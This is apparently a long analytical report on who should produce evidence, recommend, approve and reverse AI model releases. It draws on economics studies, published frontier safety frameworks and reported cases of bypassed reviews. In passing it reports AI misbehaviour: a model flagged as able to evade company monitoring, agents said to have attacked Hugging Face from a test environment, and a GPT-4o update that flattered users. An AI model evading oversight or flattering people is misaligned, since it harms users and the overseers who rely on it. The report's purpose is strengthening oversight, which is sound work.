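Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, although adjusting for this left the main findings on reporting much the same. The study also covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The clean-up depended on plants knowing that the regulator would act on honest reports. The regulator closed plants or cut off their electricity mainly when readings were far above the limit, and the plants at risk of this were the ones that reduced their pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

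### A successor who will see the file

A reviewer can have a conflict of interest without owing anything to the proposer. Someone who cleared a model in March has a reason to play down a flaw that turns up in September, because the flaw suggests the first review was poor.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found this problem in the Argentine business of a multinational bank. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated the firm's risk every month, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own earlier advice. The bank recommended that no officer keep the same borrower for more than three years. The data cover 100 officers and 1,248 firms between 1997 and 2004, though the main analysis stops in 2001.

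Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. Over the first two years of a relationship, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1, the safest rating, after accounting for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the gap in default rates was 28 percentage points. Computer-generated ratings of the same firms, based on their accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern.

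The change also appeared among officers who in the end kept their borrowers, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. Officers' career concerns help to explain the change. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. A new officer could report bad news in the first six months without harming their own career. In the published article, Hertzberg and colleagues (2010) add that the policy made the bank's lending more sensitive to officers' reports.

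The bank used only one rotation period, so the study cannot show whether two years would have been better than three. Candour also faded, and ratings started to lose their value again, once the new officer had a history with the firm. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found that rotating loan officers can hurt performance. They argue that when the important information is hard to verify, managers can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad outcome, so both may put in less effort. This is a concern for AI safety reviews because much of what a reviewer knows about a model is an impression built up over months of testing.

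### Two people on the same side

Laboratory results on second signatures are less encouraging. In Schickora's game, one player could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled before it reached the official. An official who accepted could then pay 4 units to give the briber 16, which cost the public 24. That loss fell on four other participants in some sessions and on a donation to Doctors without Borders in others.

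In the four-eyes version, two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal. If the officials had decided independently, the rule should have reduced corruption.

In Schickora's bribery experiment, having two officials decide together increased corruption, because they did not make up their minds independently. Arguments about profit dominated their messages and crowded out concern for others. Pairs were also better than individuals at building the trust with the briber needed for a corrupt deal. Splitting the bribe does not explain the result, since in one version each official received as much as a single official would have.

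*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested the four-eyes principle on the people offering bribes, by requiring two of them to decide on the bribe. The requirement made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schickora's participants played ten rounds with the same partners, so repetition alone cannot account for the different results. The two experiments put the second person on different sides of the deal, and the effect of the four-eyes principle on corruption remains unsettled.

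Schickora's officials both gained from the corrupt deal, while the bank's risk managers had no such interest in approving a loan. An outsider also seems to help in the laboratory. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries and found substantially less bribery when a monitor might detect, report and penalise it. They attribute the drop to people's belief that the monitor would expose them.

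A person with authority over the others may still prefer not to check their work. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could make money by cheating when they reported their own performance on a task to a leader, who could choose whether to check. Participants regarded leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. This happened when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. Karg and colleagues measured relationships, not the quality of decisions, but they identified a pressure that economic models of rubber-stamping leave out. An approver who has been passing files without checking them may become less popular with the people who send them if she starts asking for the raw test results.

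These games leave out much of office life, including professional duties and the possibility of a lawsuit. They are most relevant when both people signing off gain from the launch, such as a head of product and a head of sales whose bonuses depend on it.

### From mortgages to model releases

Nobody could repeat Berg's study on AI releases. Suppose one release in ten turned out to be seriously unsafe without a second review and one in twenty with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 430 releases with a second review and 430 without, which would take 43 years at 20 releases a year. The bank in Berg's study had thousands of loans on each side of its cutoff and a clear definition of failure, which was a payment 90 days late or a judgement that the borrower was unlikely to pay. People can dispute for years whether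 a model release went badly, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

Reviewers also get better with practice. A risk manager who reads hundreds of mortgage files learns to recognize a bad one, but a safety group may see only a handful of major releases a year, each with abilities that the previous model lacked. The studies don't show whether review of AI releases would have a smaller or larger effect than review at Berg's bank, where it halved defaults. The effect could be much smaller, even with equally good incentives, because the reviewers have less practice. It could also be larger if the people proposing releases are more careless than the loan officers were.

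The loss from a default fell mainly on the bank, so the bank had strong reason to want its risk managers to succeed. Pollution in Gujarat harmed people outside the factories, as an unsafe model harms people outside the company. The auditing experiment is therefore the closer parallel, and it is also the study in which a second body without independence did worst. Its auditors reported to a regulator that made the decisions, much as a recommender reports to an approver, whereas Berg's risk managers could refuse a loan themselves. Neither study measures what happens when an approver receives honest advice and overrules it.

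The findings about incentives should carry over to AI sign-off better than the effect sizes. Loan officers paid by volume and auditors paid by the plants they audited skewed their figures, as theory would predict. Loan officers also did so to protect their reputations. An AI product team with a launch date has similar motives. People became more accurate when someone outside the arrangement could repeat their measurements or take over their files, and such a check does not require thousands of decisions to compare.

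There are also far more tests than releases. A single model may go through hundreds of test runs before launch, many of them similar and all with results that another team can reproduce. A company could have an independent group repeat a random fifth of these runs, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Within weeks, it could learn whether the product team's reports are accurate, but not whether the tests cover the right dangers.

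Buying AI tools resembles lending more than releasing major models does, at least in a large organisation that buys dozens of similar products a year. Such an organisation can require a second approval above a risk cutoff and compare how the tools on either side perform. There is already some experimental evidence on people who review an algorithm's lending decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that these reviewers' interventions improved outcomes only when they relied on identifiable signals rather than intuition.

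## Assigning the roles for an AI model release

An organisation setting up release sign-off has to decide who produces the evidence, who turns it into a recommendation, who appoints and can remove the recommender, who approves the release, who can reverse the approval, and what happens when time is short. Poor early choices can undermine good later ones. For example, a board that can reverse any release will rarely do so if the product team wrote the only test report it sees.

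The largest AI developers address these roles in their published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle the most severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists plans for internal and external oversight among the features the frameworks share.

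The frameworks have a narrow scope. OpenAI's covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The deleted files in the invented case would not count, so a company also needs a sign-off for ordinary harms. The frameworks are still the best worked examples of how to assign the roles.

### Who produces the evidence

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests of what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest a dangerous level of capability. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts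 to get dangerous help out of the model. If the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, a Safeguards Report follows. It covers the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence.

Fixing scores in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, and the group's right to order more tests helps protect it against one-sided evidence. But the framework doesn't specify which team runs the tests, and OpenAI brings in outside testers only when it decides a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

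This work belonged to OpenAI's preparedness team, whose job was to find out whether models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, a senior person is in charge of each subject, but Constantin worries that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

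Some dangers span more than one subject. OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction, which might let it get past the monitoring the company uses to track every other risk. A report on the model's hacking could be accurate and still miss this danger if the people who wrote it never saw the tests of how long the model can work alone. When experts divide the evidence by subject, someone has to write the page that combines it.

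Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Anthropic then asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may use these comments to improve the report, but the approvers also receive the comments. This rule takes little effort and lets an approver spend her time on the points in dispute, which she couldn't identify from the finished report alone.

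When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind uses a safety case, which it defines as an assessable argument that shows how the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). The people who write a safety case try to show that the model is safe enough, so it needs at least one reader whose job is to look for flaws in the argument.

The people who built a model should probably run many of the tests, because they know best how to bring out its full abilities. An unskilled tester can make a dangerous model look harmless, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the recommender should choose the tests, see every run and have a separate team repeat a random sample.

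Somebody must also decide whether a release needs the procedure. If the product team decides, it can avoid the procedure by calling a new model an update. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as changes that make an earlier report out of date, such as letting customers retrain a model. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs a full new assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google DeepMind believes the difference could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. This saves work on minor updates, but it relies on a quick judgement about the same question the full assessment would answer.

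### Who makes the recommendation

For a model at the High level, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can reach one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently, and it recommends release.
- It asks for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- It finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends other release conditions, or stronger safeguards, that would be enough.

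The group must be confident before it recommends a release, so doubt counts against releasing. However, the list does not include outright refusal. A group that finds the safeguards inadequate is supposed to recommend a remedy, and OpenAI wants the group's demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible. The safety group in the invented case did this when it recommended a release without file access.

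A specific condition is easier for an approver to act on than a bare no, and harder to dismiss as excessive caution. But sometimes a safety group can see a danger without knowing how to fix it. If it can choose only from these findings, it will tend to ask for more tests, which looks like stalling. A company that copies the list should add a finding that the group knows of no condition that would make the release safe enough.

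The recommender can assess only the risk, or also judge whether the benefits justify it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and leadership decides whether to accept it. At Anthropic, the Risk Report describes the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's approach gives the approver a complete argument, but it requires safety experts to weigh benefits that others may understand better. OpenAI's approach makes an override easier to spot, because an executive who releases a model despite a finding about risk has to accept that risk in her own name.

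### Who appoints and removes the recommender

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair, a post OpenAI expects to rotate, makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's recommendation can depend on one appointee's judgement. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework.

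The weakest part of the design is its protection of members' independence. A member who opposes a release in March may need the chief executive's goodwill to keep her seat in June. The framework has no rule on dismissing members during the year and does not require them to come from outside the teams that gain from a launch.

OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to bring in fresh perspectives and allows reappointment to preserve experience. Rotation may also make reviewers more candid, as it did with the Argentine loan officers, but at OpenAI the same person appoints both the reviewer and the successor, which may weaken this effect. A one-year term also gives reviewers little time to learn to judge the evidence, since most of it arrives only when a major model is ready.

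A company could instead let a board committee appoint the chair for a single term of, say, three years, and require the committee's consent to any earlier removal. The chair would not need to seek reappointment, but a successor would still read the files. However, outside directors may not know who is competent, and executives can make the job difficult for a chair they did not want. A reasonable compromise is to have the chief executive nominate the chair and the committee confirm the choice, with only the committee able to remove the chair.

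A start-up with 30 employees can't staff a separate safety group, but it can hire an outside evaluator, provided that a director with no role in the product chooses and pays them. The Gujarat experiment is a reason not to leave that choice to the head of product.

### Who approves

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, leadership makes all final decisions. It receives the group's recommendation and rationale, accepts any remaining risk and decides whether the release goes ahead. This is a pure form of the advisory model, and it makes one person answerable for the result. But the appendix doesn't bar the chief executive from designating the head of the product team to make the decision, who would then approve their own proposal. A company that adopts this rule should name the possible designees beforehand and exclude anyone who proposes releases.

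At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approve the Risk Report. They determine whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any resulting release or development plans. Presumably both must agree, which would let the officer stop a release by withholding approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power. Anthropic sets no rule for a disagreement between the two, so a company that copies the arrangement should state in writing that the release waits until both agree.

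The officer also oversees the policy's implementation and resources, interprets the policy, and proposes changes to it. As one of the two approvers, the officer therefore judges an assessment produced by their own programme. If the assessment missed something, the officer has much the same reason to overlook it as a loan officer has to overlook trouble at a firm he recommended. Anthropic recognises this conflict in its handling of complaints. Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint that concerns the officer. The policy has no similar safeguard for approvals.

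Still, there is a good argument for the double role, because someone who runs the assessments knows enough to doubt a reassuring result, while an executive from another department might just defer to the experts. OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly but gives the adviser no power. Anthropic gives a safety official real power but lets that official judge some of their own work. A larger company could avoid both problems by having one official run the assessments and another, from outside that programme, sign off alongside the chief executive.

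Anthropic requires this approval for a periodic report instead of for each launch. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In between, the officer's duties include approving relevant releases based on existing assessments. For a company that releases models often, this keeps the full procedure from becoming routine. It also means that how much scrutiny a new model gets depends on whether Anthropic judges it significantly more capable.

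### When the argument is that rivals are just as dangerous

Approval at Anthropic moves up a level when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Suppose a new model could help an amateur produce a known pathogen, but two rival products already give much the same help. The total risk is high, but the new model adds little to it. A company that argues for release on this basis may be correct, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and each release makes the argument stronger for the next company.

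If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Trust is an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Under this rule, people less committed to the race must also review the argument from marginal risk, the one that executives in a race will find most convenient. The rule's weakness is that the policy does not name anyone to decide when marginal risk plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they also determine whether they need anyone else's approval.

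OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept similar arguments without changing the approver. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are.

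### Committees, officers and fixed consequences

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026), and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements its reviews. A committee can bring several kinds of knowledge to a decision, but responsibility for a bad one is harder to trace unless the chair signs it or the minutes record each vote. The company's Frontier Safety Framework gained a governance section in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, welcomes the update overall but calls that section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

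Microsoft's February 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's. Staff send a written recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. In it, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. That duty gives them a reason to look beyond the summary, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

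Meta's framework from the same month put more weight on what must follow from each level of risk. Meta stops development at the critical level, does not release the model at the high level, and may release it at the moderate level. Fixed consequences leave the approver less room to bargain over a result. They also shift pressure to the person who assigns the level, since anyone who wants the launch needs a moderate rating, and this makes the assessor's independence more important.

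| | Assessment or advice | Decision | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The Board can reverse it, and a board committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Subject experts, with internal criticism attached | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
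| Google DeepMind | Safety case for a model at a critical level | Launch Review forum | A council that includes Alphabet directors complements the forum |
| Microsoft (2025) | Written recommendation from staff | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The officers must judge whether the assessment was made in good faith |
| Meta (2025) | Level of risk after safeguards | Depends on the level | No release at the high level, no further development at the critical level |

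### Who can reverse the decision

Under Appendix B, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports from leadership. The Board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action where necessary.

The committee's powers have grown. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a report by the Dutch technology site Tweakers.

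OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 went further, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so a chief executive can't end the discussion by pointing out that the model passed its tests. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

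That last condition deals with a gap in Fama and Jensen's scheme, where the board acts for investors. The agreements don't guarantee that the committee hears about an override in time, because Appendix B doesn't require leadership to tell it before launch that they intend to depart from its advice. Anthropic is more specific about what its overseers receive. The chief executive and the officer must promptly send the Board and the Trust their decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism, but except in marginal-risk cases they do this after the approval.

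Reversing a release after launch may come too late. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo what the model has already done. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone may have a copy. An override about publishing weights therefore has to reach the overseer before the release.

A multinational may have more than one overseer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for regulators, gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes and refers readers to Appendix B for details of release decisions. The framework has no rule for a disagreement between the Irish directors and the committee in the United States. The simplest rule would be to release a model in a market only if the overseer for that market accepts it.

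### Who can change the rules

An approver who can change the thresholds can loosen them instead of overriding a recommendation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides in the usual way. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's rule is safer because the people who apply the policy can't loosen it on their own. The rule doesn't seem to have made change difficult, since Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026.

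Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. That framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore had to settle the standard at a bad time, when Astra's further development already depended on it.

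OpenAI had not published a new version by early December 2026. Its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stronger monitoring, alignment work and security, but no change in who recommends or approves. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety reviews during research, before internal use and before public release. The results "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group for review, and the Safety and Security Committee has oversight. If "may" means that leaders can choose whether to consult the group, the group has a weaker position than in 2025, when it was to review every release within the framework's scope, but the word could also be loose drafting. Appendix B remains the fullest public account of who decides.

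A model that can break out of a test environment can do harm long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Other developers of such models should copy a change that the November document points to, and assign the same roles for starting a large training run and for letting their own staff use the model.

### What happens when time is short

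Appendix B lets leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by never finishing its review. The group has no veto, but without this rule it could block a decision by repeatedly asking for further evaluation, since the framework sets no limit on such requests.

But under the same rule, OpenAI's leadership can release a model on which the group has given no opinion, which elsewhere would bypass the process. The group also has no guaranteed minimum period for its work.

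A fixed review period, perhaps fifteen working days for a new model and three for a small update, would protect both sides. It would start when the recommender has the final model and a complete file. If the recommender has not reported by the end, the case would go to the overseer with a note of what is missing. In the invented company, the product team filed its request on 21 September for a launch on 14 October, which would have left just enough time for the fifteen-day review. If the team had swapped in a new version of the model on 5 October, the period would have restarted and the team would have had to delay the launch.

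OpenAI uses a different default for alarms during training and testing. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For a release, leadership may go ahead even if the reviewers have not finished. The difference may be because a short pause in training is much less disruptive than a missed launch date. But a mistaken launch puts far more people at risk than a training run usually does, so an unfinished review is a poor reason to go ahead.

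The fast track in Appendix B is for a risk of severe harm that develops quickly. OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently, and the chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. Because this procedure protects against harm, a company should keep it separate from any that speeds up a launch. One safety official on duty could have authority to pause or withdraw a model at once, but restoring it would need the full sign-off.

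Urgent repairs are harder to handle because a delay leaves a known fault in use. The recommender can give a short written opinion on the repair alone within a day, and the full review can follow within a week or two. This faster process should cover only changes that fix a named fault, because otherwise teams will start to submit new features as repairs.

### Should the safety advisers have a veto?

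OpenAI's model can be criticized as weak because its safety advisers have no veto. Leadership appoints them, can decide before they report and can reject their conclusions. One proposal is to give them a veto.

Defenders of the advisory model can reply that accountability is clearer when one person decides. If the chief executive has the final say, she can't later claim that the safety group let the model through. The advisers can write what they think, without softening it to reach a deal. If they had a veto, the product team would have a reason to lobby them, and the chief executive would have a reason to choose advisers who are easily swayed.

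The reply is right about blame, but accountability improves a decision only if the decider expects somebody to examine it. That requires an overseer who reads the advice and is willing to act on it. An advisory structure also doesn't automatically make things clear to outsiders, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

A middle option between advice and veto is to let the approver overrule a refusal only if the overseer agrees. German banks do something similar when the two votes on a risky loan differ. In the earlier example of 30 sound and 10 unsafe proposals, an approver who overrules a quarter of the refusals adds an average of 0.75 sound and 2 unsafe releases. If the overseer judges those cases independently and, like the recommender, approves 90% of sound proposals and 20% of unsafe ones, the averages fall to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 sound releases and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 unsafe ones.

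| Rule for a refusal | Sound proposals released (of 30) | Unsafe proposals released (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The approver may overrule it alone | 27.75 | 4 |
| The approver needs the overseer's agreement | 27.7 | 2.4 |
| The refusal is final | 27 | 2 |

The overseer would need to read fewer than three files in two years, and would stop four fifths of the extra unsafe releases while blocking almost no sound ones. This works only if the overseer reads the recommender's own advice, because a board committee that sees only the approver's summary will mostly agree with the approver.

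A veto stops the remaining 0.4 unsafe releases but also blocks about 0.7 sound ones. It is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good. This is the same threshold as before, and the severe harms in OpenAI's framework far exceed it. But the calculation assumes that the recommender judges just as well after receiving the veto. That is doubtful if the chief executive can replace the advisers every year, because the veto gives her a much stronger reason to pick agreeable ones. The advisers should therefore have secure appointments before they receive a veto.

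Once the recommender is secure, a company should require the recommender's agreement for any release that could cause severe or irreversible harm. For other releases, it can keep a single approver and notify the overseer before launch whenever the approver overrides the recommender's refusal. One named executive still signs every release, so the company keeps most of the clarity that the advisory model's defenders value.

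### A checklist for assigning the roles

1. Name the decisions that need a sign-off. Include large training runs and internal use if the model could do harm before release.
2. Let someone outside the product team decide whether a particular model or update is covered.
3. Give the recommender the right to choose tests, see every run and order more. Name one person to combine evidence from different subjects.
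4. Allow the recommender to approve, set conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse outright, and send any internal criticism to the approver unedited.
5. Have the overseer confirm the recommender's appointment and consent to any removal. Keep the recommender's pay and budget out of the proposer's hands.
6. Name one approver for each type of release, with deputies, and exclude anyone who proposed it.
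7. Decide which releases need the recommender's agreement. For the rest, send every override of a refusal to the overseer before launch.
8. Start the review period when the final model and the complete file arrive. If it runs out, the case goes to the overseer and the release waits.
9. Let one safety official pause or withdraw a model immediately, but require the full procedure to restore it.
10. Require the overseer's approval for any change to these rules or to the release thresholds, and don't change them for a model already under review.

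## How release sign-off has been bypassed, delayed and overruled

Outsiders rarely see how a release is signed off. Much of what they know about sign-off at OpenAI comes from former staff and from a trial in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk accused Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and others of betraying its charitable purpose. Most of the evidence about Meta comes from a leaked document and a state's lawsuit. In several of these cases, the people involved still disagree about what happened.

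### A live test before the safety board's review

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. In a document for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in other products. Staff prepare a file for the board on the model's risks and what they have done about them. Microsoft then runs its own safety review of the finished product. The companies used the joint process for GPT-4, among other models.

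In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. According to a summary of their article, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft bypassed the board rather than overruling it, because the board had made no recommendation. Microsoft both proposed and approved the test, though the name of the person who made the decision does not appear to be public.

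Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, described this denial and wrote that Microsoft changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The letter predates the New Yorker article, so Madhyamam is wrong to date Microsoft's admission to after the article.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that the company's leaders did not learn of it at the time, but somebody there must have known to advise against it. OpenAI's board found out by chance. According to a passage from *The New Yorker* quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then a director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India as she was leaving a board meeting. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Windows Central gives much the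 same account, based on separate reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

Live tests are prone to this kind of bypass because a team can regard a small trial as research. That view is harder to justify if the company's rules require a review before anyone outside the company uses the model.

### A claim that no review was needed

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described an attempted bypass in sworn video testimony that the court heard on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. According to AI Directory, Murati checked the claim with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and made sure the model went through review anyway.

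In court the next day, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they disagree about whether the review took place. Molo was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo had asked him to assume, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman did what Molo described.

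Altman's reported answers concerned his honesty in general. When Molo asked if he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Tech Brew reported that his lawyers called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor. The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whether Murati was right.

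Murati's account is credible, but it is one person's recollection of a conversation. She now runs a rival company, which gives her some reason to damage OpenAI. But she was under oath, and she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported.

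On that account, the safeguard that worked was Murati checking with the lawyer who had supposedly granted the exemption. A company can make this check routine by accepting exemptions only in writing from the person with authority to grant them.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

An overseer who hears the recommender's findings only from the chief executive can't tell whether the account is accurate. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. It is unclear whether OpenAI released the other two without approval, which would have been a bypass. Either way, the directors were misinformed about what the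 joint safety board had approved.

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). She also said the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, according to a separate Fortune article (2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that launch. Zilis has four children with Musk and is not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's.

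Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, answered that a law firm's review had found that the directors did not dismiss Altman because of concerns about product safety. The review did not lead to a published report, which thezvi criticises. Taylor's answer concerns why the directors dismissed Altman. They could have done so for other reasons and still have received a wrong account of the three approvals.

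### When testers had only an impression

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that automated tests looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had used the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had no score to set against the good results. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

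The testers were the closest thing to a recommender, but they gave impressions, and OpenAI did not describe any formal recommendation against the launch. The launch therefore overrode them only in a loose sense. OpenAI did not say who approved it. Nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events, although it comes from the company's own account.

Much of the favourable evidence also had the same weakness, in that it measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem, and the trial before launch measured much the same thing as those ratings. A model that has learned to please people will do well in such a trial, so the good result was not independent evidence that the model was sound. The testers' impressions were a separate source of evidence, but the approver discounted them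 because they were hard to measure.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. This gives testers more influence, but they still need someone to turn their doubts into a recommendation. An approver can easily dismiss a comment that the model "feels off", but has to answer a specific request such as "do not release until we have tested how it responds to someone with delusions".

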